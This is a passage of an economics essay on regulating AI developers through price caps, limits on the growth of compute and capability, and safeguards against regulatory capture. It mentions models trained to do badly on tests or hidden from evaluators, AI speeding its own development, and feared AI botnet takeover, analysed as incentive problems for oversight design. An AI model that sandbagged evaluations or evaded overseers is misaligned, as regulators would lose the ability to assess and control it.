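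A menu becomes harder to run when the contract comes up for renewal. The low-cost developer reveals its type by taking the fixed price, so the regulator can offer it $900 million next time and leave it no rent. If it poses as a high-cost developer, it earns $50 million from the first contract and $100 million from the second, because the regulator will offer a fixed price of $1,000 million. This is the ratchet effect, in which a firm is reluctant to perform well now because the regulator will demand more later.

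The regulator could try to make honesty profitable by giving the low-cost developer all $150 million at the start. That would require a first fixed price of $1,050 million. But the high-cost developer would accept that price too, earn $50 million and quit before the second contract.

A binding promise not to use what the regulator learns from the first contract would solve the problem, but regulators have trouble keeping such promises. In 1991 the British telephone regulator raised BT's X from 4.5 to 6.25, although 4.5 was supposed to last until at least 1992. Sappington notes that regulators who cannot commit themselves may do better with ordinary rate-of-return rules, which depend less on promises.

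### The record in Britain and the United States

BT's productivity rose 21.8 percent between 1984 and 1987. Kwoka attributes 22 percent of that increase, or less than 5 percentage points, to the combined change in ownership and regulation, as reported by Sappington. From 1984 to 1993, the price of BT's peak-time long-distance calls fell by more than 60 percent after inflation, while the line rental rose by about 5 percent. BT's return on capital rose from under 17 percent in 1984 to over 21 percent in 1991 and 1992.

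BT's service got worse before it improved. Foreman-Peck's *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom* reports that public concern peaked in 1987, when 23 percent of BT's pay telephones were out of order, up from 17 percent in 1986. A rival, Mercury, then got permission to run pay telephones, and by 1989 fewer than 5 percent of BT's were out of order. BT also had to publish quality figures and faced financial penalties, so the improvement can't be credited to competition from Mercury alone.

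*The Restructuring and Privatisation of Electricity Distribution and Supply Businesses in England and Wales* (Domah and Pollitt, 2001) found that privatisation brought substantial net benefits, but that consumers began to gain only in 2000. A price cap can raise efficiency for a decade before customers receive much of the savings.

In 2013 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, began replacing the old formula with RIIO, short for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". The first controls lasted eight years instead of five. Companies earned rewards or paid penalties for results such as reliability and customer satisfaction, and shared any overspending or underspending with customers. Ofgem also added a fixed proportion of total spending to the rate base, whether companies spent it on cables or on software to manage demand. This removes much of the Averch–Johnson effect, because companies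 no longer earn more by choosing cables over software.

Setting the targets remained a problem under RIIO. In *Energy Consumers' Missing Billions* (2017), the charity Citizens Advice estimated that energy networks would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profits over the eight years. For the controls that began in 2021, Ofgem returned to five-year periods, lowered the allowed return and made companies give back part of any unusually high earnings. About 30 years after electricity privatisation, British regulators were again paying close attention to profits, though they had kept the incentives to cut costs.

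American telephone regulation offers more comparisons because states changed their rules at different times. All 50 used rate-of-return regulation in 1985. By 2000 only seven did, and 40 used price caps. The studies Sappington reviews found smaller improvements in costs than theory would suggest. Shin and Ying found operating costs about 1 percent higher under the new rules, and Ai and Sappington found no difference. Tardiff and Taylor found that productivity grew 2.8 percentage points a year faster, but Resende found no effect.

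Crandall and Waverman found basic local service about 10 percent cheaper under price caps than under rate-of-return rules. But Blank and colleagues found that the regional companies charged about 12 percent more for short long-distance calls in states with the new rules. Voters notice local rates, so the companies may have kept those low and made up the money elsewhere.

The effect on investment looks stronger. Greenstein and colleagues estimated that price caps doubled the installation of fibre-optic cable, but the gain almost disappeared if a company also had to share its earnings with customers. Ai and Sappington found smaller increases in a later period. They also found that companies earned about 16 percent more under price caps. Their results on quality were mixed, with slower repairs but fewer customer complaints to the state commissions.

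States often relaxed their rules where competition was already growing, so competition may explain some of these gains. The disappointing results on costs also fit the ratchet effect. If a regulator takes back high profits at each review, a price cap works much like a rate case with a fixed timetable.

### A cap on AI prices

From the start, the formula had an obvious weakness when applied to fast-moving technology. Within days of the report's publication, a member of the British Parliament asked whether the formula assumed that equipment would not become significantly cheaper (Hansard, 1983).

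Suppose an AI service costs $10 per million tokens and inflation is 3 percent. With X = 5, the cap falls 2 percent a year. If market prices halve every year, the cap never binds. To keep up, the regulator would need X = 53, since 1 + 0.03 − 0.53 = 0.5. But if the company's costs halve for two years and then fall by only 10 percent a year, it can't cover them:

| Year | Cap with X = 5 | Market price if it halves yearly, and cap with X = 53 | Company's cost if progress slows |
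|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $9.80 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $9.60 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $9.41 | $1.25 | $2.25 |
| 4 | $9.22 | $0.63 | $2.03 |
| 5 | $9.04 | $0.31 | $1.82 |

After five years, the loose cap is 29 times the market price, and the tight one is about a sixth of the company's cost.

Recent evidence suggests that assuming prices halve every year is reasonable for some services and badly wrong for others. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. With 3 percent inflation, X would be about 50 for economy models and 39 for mid-tier ones. If a regulator applied the economy figure to a mid-tier model, the cap would be about 60 percent too low after five years.

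Estimates differ far more when they hold performance constant. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and doubts that the fastest declines will continue. To match a 9-fold fall, X would have to be 91.9, which would cut a $10 price to $1.11. To match a 900-fold fall, X would have to be 102.9, which would cut it to about one cent, and an X of 103 would cut it to zero.

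A regulator would also have to decide what to cap. Developers tend to leave the prices of old models alone, according to *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, so a cap that tightened every year would bind mainly on models that customers were abandoning. A new model has no earlier price to start from. If the regulator left new models out, a developer could escape the cap by releasing one. If it gave every new model last year's price per token, it might make the best ones unprofitable, because much of the recent progress on tests has come from models that cost more to run, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Capping the price of a fixed level of performance would avoid this, but only if the chosen test measured what customers wanted. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics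 test and 3.23-fold on another.

Some of the forecasting risk is avoidable. The cap on British Gas passed the cost of buying gas on to customers, who benefited when that cost fell, according to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*. A price cap on AI could do the same with the market price of renting chips, leaving the developer responsible for how efficiently it used them. A chip shortage would then be less of a risk to the developer, though slow progress in software could still ruin it.

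More frequent reviews would also help, and they would weaken incentives less than they do for a power company. If a better way of running a model saves $100 million a year but becomes obsolete after two years, a developer that makes the change just after a yearly review still keeps half the savings. But each review would have to be much quicker than a nine-month electricity rate case.

A regulator could also tie the cap to what other companies charge. New York used a version of this in 1995, when it let its main telephone company extend a favourable plan if its prices were at least 4.5 percent below an index of other large companies' prices and its service was good enough. For AI, this would track progress much better than a forecast. But it would require several independent developers with similar products, and if those exist, customers probably don't need a price cap.

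### Savings the regulator cannot see

Strong incentives to cut costs can also reward a firm for cutting things that matter. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured task.

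Careful safety work could suffer in the same way under a price cap. Suppose an AI developer spends z million dollars a year on work the regulator can't see, such as investigating strange test results. This brings the developer 8√z million in reputation and avoided lawsuits, and brings outsiders another 20√z million. If the developer keeps a share b of every dollar it saves, the work effectively costs it bz, so it maximises

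8√z − bz, which gives z = 16/b².

Under a fixed price (b = 1), the developer spends $16 million. If it keeps half of its savings, it spends $64 million. The best amount for the developer and outsiders together is $196 million.

Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises the net benefit of the hidden work from $96 million to $160 million. With the cost-cutting possibilities in the training-run example, it also reduces the net gain from economising from $100 million to $75 million, so the weaker incentive is better by $39 million. Lowering b further to 0.25 would make little difference, since it would add $32 million from safety and lose $31 million from economising.

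This calculation somewhat overstates the case for weak incentives, because it assumes that the developer values safety work and will do more of it when customers share the cost. Managers who don't value it could spend the money on a bigger marketing department instead. A cap below cost is worse, since a developer that is losing money will look for savings that nobody will notice soon.

Telephone regulators responded to the danger with explicit quality standards. New York set targets for how quickly the company restored service and answered customers' calls, and fined it $46.1 million in 1996 for missing some of them. Illinois raised X when service was poor. An AI regulator could set similar targets for outages, response times and accuracy on secret test questions. These would also make it harder for a company to swap in a cheaper model without telling anyone.

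These penalties work best for faults that happen every day. A developer might stop investigating strange test results and see no visible consequence for years. Fines for slow answers could make it move engineers from that work to speeding up the service, so adding more measured targets can make unmeasured work worse.

Reimbursing safety spending separately, outside the price cap, would be safer. British regulators did this with the cost of gas. The developer would then save nothing by cutting safety spending, but it would have a reason to relabel ordinary engineers as safety staff, since every dollar it moved out of the capped budget would add a dollar of profit. Auditors could catch the crudest relabelling from payroll records, but the regulator would need people inside the company, like the evaluators in the SAFE draft, to find out whether the safety staff were investigating anything.

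## Limits on how fast compute or capability may grow

Lawmakers have begun to consider a kind of rate regulation that limits how fast AI developers can improve their models, rather than what they can charge. Hashim and colleagues call the draft SAFE AI Act the first bill to address this directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

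This wording leaves the hardest choices to CAISI, because a bound on capabilities works very differently from a bound on inputs. If companies propose their own bounds, CAISI will also be at a disadvantage, because the companies know far better than the government how fast they could improve. The British Treasury had the same problem when it bargained with BT over X.

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The SAFE draft would not override a stronger state law, so a developer might have to obey both.

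### The two "pacing" texts

The idea gained support inside the industry first. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). This is a much weaker request than an immediate slowdown, since *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

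The employees turned to the government because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress immediately, both because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposes evaluators inside each company, then common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt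 at agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added speed limits on self-improvement to a list of principles for legislation. One such limit is the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

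Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model, and each model has to help build the next. With no waiting period, the developer completes about three generations a year. Requiring a 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successor reduces that to 2.7, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 1.7. A waiting period is fairly easy to check, since that takes only a date and a record of what the model worked on. But it doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and older models can keep working on the successor during the wait.

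Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar said on social media that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned. A growth limit would only delay such systems. If the effective power of training runs grew 12-fold a year without a limit, it would rise a thousandfold in under three years. With growth limited to twofold a year, the same increase would take about ten years.

### Three things the law could limit

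The SAFE draft's phrase about capabilities or inputs covers at least three kinds of limit.

| Limit on | Who measures it | How a developer could evade it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer counts operations, and inspectors compare the total with chip and power records | Split one run into several, or train a model on the answers of a larger one elsewhere | Better algorithms and data, more experiments, more computation when the model answers |
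| Total research inputs | Auditors add up the chips, staff and AI labour used for research | Record research as customer service, or move it to another company | Better ideas, research that others publish |
| Measured capability | Government or independent evaluators run tests | Keep the best version away from the testers, or train it to do badly | Abilities that the tests omit |

Training compute is the easiest of the three to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a study from Epoch AI, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to measure this. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is an improvement of roughly threefold a year, so if the law freezes the size of a training run at C, its effective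 size after t years is

E = C × 3ᵗ.

After two years, a training run with a fixed amount of computation is as effective as a run with an estimated nine times as much would have been at the start. The computation needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months (95 percent confidence interval). Over two years, a 14-month halving time would make the fixed run 3.3 times as effective, and a 5-month halving time would make it 28 times as effective.

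Freezing training compute would still slow progress considerably. Suppose compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for leading models up to 2024. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the combined growth is 12-fold a year. A developer with frozen compute would need two years to make a ninefold gain that would otherwise take about 11 months.

Slowing growth further requires shrinking the cap. Holding growth in effective computing power to twofold a year would mean cutting permitted computation by a third each year. With that cut, effective power would grow 1.2-fold a year if efficiency improved at the slow end of the estimate, and 3.5-fold at the fast end. The SAFE draft's 18-month delay is also a problem, because efficiency gains alone would make today's chips about five times as effective in that time.

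Threefold a year may be too high for a world with frozen compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, repeated some past improvements in small experiments. Most of the historical gain seemed to come from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, so progress might slow if runs stopped growing. But AI may also speed up the search for better methods. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If efficiency research sped up that much, a training run with the same compute would be about 81 times as effective after two years.

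A cap on training compute would also encourage this research, because developers would spend money they could no longer put into bigger training runs on the next most useful thing. Suppose a developer's progress is √(TR), where T is its spending on final training runs and R its spending on experiments and other research, both in billions of dollars. With $8 billion, it does best to spend $4 billion on each, which gives 4 units of progress. If the law limits T to $2 billion, the developer can move the rest to research and still get about 3.5 units, only 13 percent less. To get back to 4 units, it would have to raise R to $8 billion, bringing its total spending to $10 billion.

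Limiting total research inputs would prevent most of this shifting, but someone would have to count the work that AI does. Engineers' salaries appear in a developer's accounts, but copies of a model searching for better algorithms may look just like copies serving customers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would be a start. It would let federal evaluators request developers' own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work done without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides).

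A limit on measured capability targets the danger most directly, and it applies whether an improvement comes from chips or ideas. But it depends entirely on the tests and on evaluators' access to the best models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

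### What happened when governments limited fishing boats

Fisheries have the longest record with this kind of problem. When anyone may fish, boats take too many fish, and for decades governments responded by limiting what fishermen could use. After Canada capped the number of salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969, owners replaced small boats with bigger ones. When the government then restricted tonnage, owners bought more powerful engines and better gear. Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004), in *Technical Efficiency Effects of Input Controls*, found a similar pattern among Australian prawn boats, where rules limited hull size and engine power. The boats became less efficient as owners substituted equipment that the rules didn't cover.

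The Canadian halibut fishery shows how quickly such a fleet's fishing power can grow. *Private Property and Economic Efficiency* (Grafton, Squires and Fox, 2000) describes how the government limited the fishery to 435 licensed boats from 1979 and closed each season once the fleet had caught a fixed total. Every owner wanted to catch as much as possible before the closure, and the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990. In 1991 the government gave each boat its own share of the total. The season immediately lengthened to more than 200 days, because nobody could take another boat's share by fishing first.

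Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 121 fisheries that divided the catch into shares with thousands that didn't. By 2003, collapse was about half as common in the fisheries with shares. Governments may have introduced shares where the fish were already doing better, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. But together with the halibut seasons, the comparison is good evidence that limiting the catch works better than limiting the boats, at least when each owner has a separate limit.

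For AI, this favours limiting capability over limiting chips. It also suggests avoiding a national total of training compute that developers can use first come, first served, which would probably start a rush like the six-day halibut season. The parallel is weakest on measurement, because an inspector can weigh halibut on the dock but nobody has a comparable way to measure what a model can do. Until someone does, a cap on chips may be the best substitute, as long as the regulator expects developers to find some ways around it.

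### When a firm limit beats a charge

A government could also charge for speed and let each developer decide how fast to go. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for a regulator that is unsure what restraint costs firms. A limit fixes the amount of restraint but may turn out to be very expensive. A charge controls the cost of the last bit of restraint, but the firms may end up showing too little or too much. The expected advantage of the charge is

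σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² measures the uncertainty about firms' costs, c is how steeply the cost of each further unit of restraint rises, and b is how steeply its benefit to the public falls. When b is greater than c, the limit is better.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to wait between models. The sixth month of waiting should cost developers about $6 billion, and each month costs $1 billion more than the one before, but the true costs could all be $2 billion higher or all $2 billion lower. The first month is worth $21 billion to the public, and each later month is worth $3 billion less than the one before, so the sixth is worth $6 billion. The regulator could require a six-month wait, or it could charge developers $6 billion for each month their wait falls short of a year. Under the charge, developers would wait four months if their costs were high and eight if they were low. The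 six-month rule is better by $4 billion on average, because a four-month wait is dangerously short and the last two months of an eight-month wait are worth little. If the benefit fell by only $0.5 billion a month and the sixth month were still worth $6 billion, the charge would be better by $1 billion on average.

The downsides of slowing AI are hard to know. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, point out that cures for diseases could come later, though they support preparing now in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The benefit of waiting probably falls steeply around the time it takes to test a model and fix the problems found. An extra week could prevent a catastrophe before that point but may achieve very little after it. I think this makes a firm limit better for catastrophic risks, while a charge looks better for harms that grow gradually with the speed of progress,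 such as job losses.

Weitzman's result, however, assumes that the regulator can limit whatever causes the harm, and a compute cap limits only compute. If the effective power of a run with fixed compute could rise anywhere from 3.3-fold to 28-fold in two years, the cap gives the public much less certainty than one would expect from a limit.

### Reporting a sudden jump

A limit on capability also gives a developer a reason to hide its best results. Suppose the law lets a model's score on an official index rise by 20 points a year, and a new training method unexpectedly produces a gain of 35. If the developer reports the full gain, it must hold the model back for nine months. If each month of delay costs $1 billion, reporting the gain costs the developer $9 billion. It could instead show the evaluators a weaker version and keep the strong one for its own research.

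If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the fine has to exceed $30 billion to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. If evaluators inside the company detect 90 percent of such cases, a fine of $10 billion would be enough. Even this is far more than the fines in current bills. At the July FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for 27 years for the fines to reach $10 billion.

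The ratchet effect gives developers more reason to conceal their progress. If CAISI tightened the next bound whenever a developer reported rapid progress, even a developer comfortably within its limit would want to understate its gains, leaving CAISI with the least information about the models it most needs to understand.

A better rule would require extra tests when a developer promptly reports a jump, but would not fine the developer or tighten its bound the following year. The delay would still cost the developer money, so the rule would work only if evaluators could test unfinished models without warning. CAISI could let the developer use the model for safety research during the wait, which would make reporting less costly and might improve the eventual release.

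### China and the antitrust problem

A limit on American developers does not bind Chinese ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

A unilateral American limit can delay progress at the frontier only by the length of the American lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a limit halves their speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 12 months, at a level the Americans would have reached in six without the limit, so the limit has delayed that level by six months. They would catch up sooner under a stricter limit and later under a looser one, but the delay at that point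 would still equal the original lead.

The year or two Amodei hopes for would therefore require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and make American models harder to steal or copy. Even without these measures, Chinese progress might slow if it depends partly on imitating American models. In that case, even a unilateral limit would provide more than six months.

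American companies could act sooner by agreeing on limits among themselves, but antitrust law is an obstacle. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Courts are wary of such agreements because rivals that jointly hold back a better product can keep prices high. Good motives may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had agreed not to compete on price.

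A statutory limit largely avoids this difficulty, since each company obeys the government and needs no deal with its rivals. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage in which Amodei also calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. It still matters who designs the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race, and critics suspect that the leaders want protection.

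A limit on each developer's growth rate could protect the leading developer from competition, even if nobody intended it. Suppose one developer has a capability score of 100, another has 50, and the law lets each double its score in a year. They can then reach 200 and 100, and the follower can never overtake a leader that uses its full allowance. A common ceiling of 200 would slow the leader just as much but let the follower catch up.

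## How regulators come to serve the firms they regulate

Capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from those of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the word for cases in which the industry did this deliberately. A growth limit that protects the leading developer is therefore capture only if the developer helped to bring it about. Firms can also benefit from a rule by luck. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, experienced applicants get faster answers even though nobody has influenced the agency.

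### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Economists once generally assumed that governments regulated industries to correct market failures. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, pointed out that this assumption didn't fit the regulation of trucking and airlines. American governments controlled prices and entry in both industries, though neither has an obvious tendency towards monopoly, and companies in both had supported the controls.

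In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. His argument, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, starts from the government's power to coerce, which no private firm has. A government can use this power to pay subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry with a lot at stake can help with both. Each customer loses too little to study the policy or organise against it.

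Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $10 each a year and lets five AI developers earn an extra $160 million each a year. Customers lose $1 billion and developers gain $800 million, so society is $200 million worse off. But each developer would pay up to $160 million a year to keep the rule, while a customer who spent an afternoon writing to Congress to oppose it would give up more than $10 worth of time.

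Stigler allowed for exceptions, writing that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

Peltzman, who had earlier studied the 1962 drug amendments, turned the argument into a formal model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). The politician in this model wants as much support as possible from firms and customers together. In a simple version, each $1 million of industry profit brings the politician one unit of support, and each dollar on the price loses k units. If π(p) is the industry's profit at price p, the politician maximises

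π(p) − kp,

and so raises the price only until another dollar would add less than k to profit.

Suppose a service costs $10 per customer to provide, and 50 − p million people buy it at a price of p dollars. Profit in millions of dollars is then (p − 10)(50 − p). A monopolist would charge $30 and earn $400 million. If k is 20, the politician sets the price at $20, which leaves the industry with $300 million. The politician stops short of the monopoly price because the last few dollars would add very little profit but still annoy customers.

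The political scientist Marver Bernstein had described a more gradual process in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A long public campaign produces a new agency, which starts out zealous but inexperienced. Then the public loses interest, and the agency deals with the industry every day while hearing from almost nobody else. It learns to avoid conflict and eventually mainly protects the firms. Peltzman's formula gives the same result if k falls with public attention. If k drops from 20 to 8, the politician raises the price from $20 to $26.

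Posner doubted that agencies follow such a regular life cycle. Railroads supported the first federal railroad law, in 1887, because it helped their cartels, but some later amendments were less favourable to them. Bernstein's theory also doesn't explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not stop Congress from creating it. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with the predictions of rival theories. The tentative results showed that groups other than producers had influence, and they counted against the life cycle.

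An agency could weaken with age even without industry influence. Posner suggested that legislators watch a new agency closely, then have less time for it as other problems arise. A Congress worried about AI would therefore do well to write inspection rights and long-term funding into the statute while it is still paying attention.

### Paying an agency to stay silent

Stigler made little distinction between the legislators who write the rules and the officials who apply them. Laffont and Tirole separate the two in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to learn a firm's costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm could operate cheaply, and can either report it or pretend to have found nothing. If the agency stays silent, the firm keeps its rent, so the firm will pay up to that amount for silence. The payment can take forms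 other than cash, such as a well-paid job later.

In the training-run example from the discussion of incentive contracts, Congress offers two contracts, and a low-cost developer earns a rent of 100b million dollars, where b is the share of savings that a developer keeps under the weaker contract. Now suppose Congress also has an agency that, when costs are low, has an even chance of finding proof that they are. If the agency reports the proof, Congress can pay the developer $900 million, just enough to break even.

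Jobs and favours cost the firm more than they are worth to officials. Suppose the developer must spend $4 to give officials $1 of benefit. A developer with a rent of $69 million can then buy their silence with favours worth at most about $17 million to them, and Congress can outbid it by rewarding the agency with slightly more than that whenever the agency produces proof.

| Agency | Best value of b | Average payment, including any reward |
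|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $987.5 million |
| Always reports what it finds | 0.75 | $971.9 million |
| Reports only if Congress outbids the developer | 0.69 | $976.4 million |

Even the corruptible agency saves Congress about $11 million. The threat of capture makes it worth lowering b a little, because Congress can outbid the firm for less when the firm's rent is smaller. Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that Congress should reduce the firm's stake in the agency's decisions, partly by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. Congress could also make favours harder to deliver, for example by restricting the jobs officials may take after they leave the agency.

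Paying officials enough to match a developer's offer would rarely be practical for a safety licence. If hiding a bad test result lets a developer release a model six months earlier and earn another $2 billion, it could offer favours worth $500 million, and no legislature will pay officials that much. Making sure that several people see the result is more realistic. If each examiner has a 10 percent chance of accepting the offer and they decide independently, adding a second examiner reduces the chance that the result stays hidden from 10 percent to 1 percent.

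As Laffont and Tirole point out in an earlier summary, a group's influence in this model depends on more than how much it would pay. A group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. A developer with a bad test result only needs the agency to stay silent, while the people the AI system might harm need the agency to disclose the result and may not know to ask for it.

### Capture without a bargain

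Officials can favour an industry without expecting anything in return. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. Outside experts may be captured too. Luigi Zingales has asked whether special interests capture academic economists, and AI researchers seem at least as vulnerable, because many depend on developers for computing power, access to models, or their next job.

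In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. One recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

A regulator may also depend on the industry because it knows less than the firms do. Nolan McCarty's work, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that even an honest regulator of a complicated industry may make decisions that favour the firms because it needs their information. Such regulation can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. This dependence would be a serious problem for AI, since so few new AI PhDs go into government. An agency that has to ask OpenAI how to test an OpenAI model will probably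 also adopt some of OpenAI's assumptions about which dangers matter.

### How much of this has evidence behind it

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theories and evidence of capture, mostly for utilities, and called evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Several years later, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly correct but becoming less so.

The classic evidence of capture is often weak. Stigler found that states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railroads secured stricter weight limits where trucks competed with them, which was mostly on short routes. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that safety could also explain the pattern, since sparsely populated states may have longer hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Another often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer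 who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it would grow friendlier to railroads over time. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter shows only what Olney expected the commission to do.

Carpenter and Moss would require any claim of capture to include a falsifiable account of the public interest, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused much of the shift. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. A vague statement of purpose in an AI law would therefore make capture harder to prove, and it would also make capture easier to achieve.

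Some of the better evidence of capture comes from studies of officials' careers. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann examined the decisions of American patent examiners. Examiners approved roughly 10 percentage points more applications from the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were hiring. The resulting patents attracted fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. This is close to what Laffont and Tirole's model predicts, although examiners and firms seem not to have needed an explicit deal.

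The prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been more aggressive, apparently to show their skill, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

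The two results are compatible, because employers want different things. A law firm can sell its clients the expertise of a formidable prosecutor, while a patent applicant mostly wants the patent. An AI evaluator who finds a subtle flaw might well impress a developer's safety team, but an official who refuses to approve the company's flagship model probably won't impress its management.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

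The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work.

The FAA's part in approving the 737 MAX shrank as the project went on. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. One of these plans covered the software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and that contributed to both crashes. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and the FAA's certification engineers did not fully understand the change. According to a House committee's investigation, 39 percent of the Boeing employees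 who acted for the FAA and answered an internal company survey said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA's delegation of safety checks to Boeing may not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. Boeing wanted more delegation, but Congress had encouraged it for years, and the FAA never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. Whether or not this was capture, the people judging Boeing's work needed Boeing's approval for promotion. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who does these jobs and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

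An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, since developers have the computers, the models and most of the expertise. It could reasonably let a developer's staff run the tests, but it should be more reluctant to let them decide which tests matter or whether a late change to a model requires new ones.

### Industries that lost

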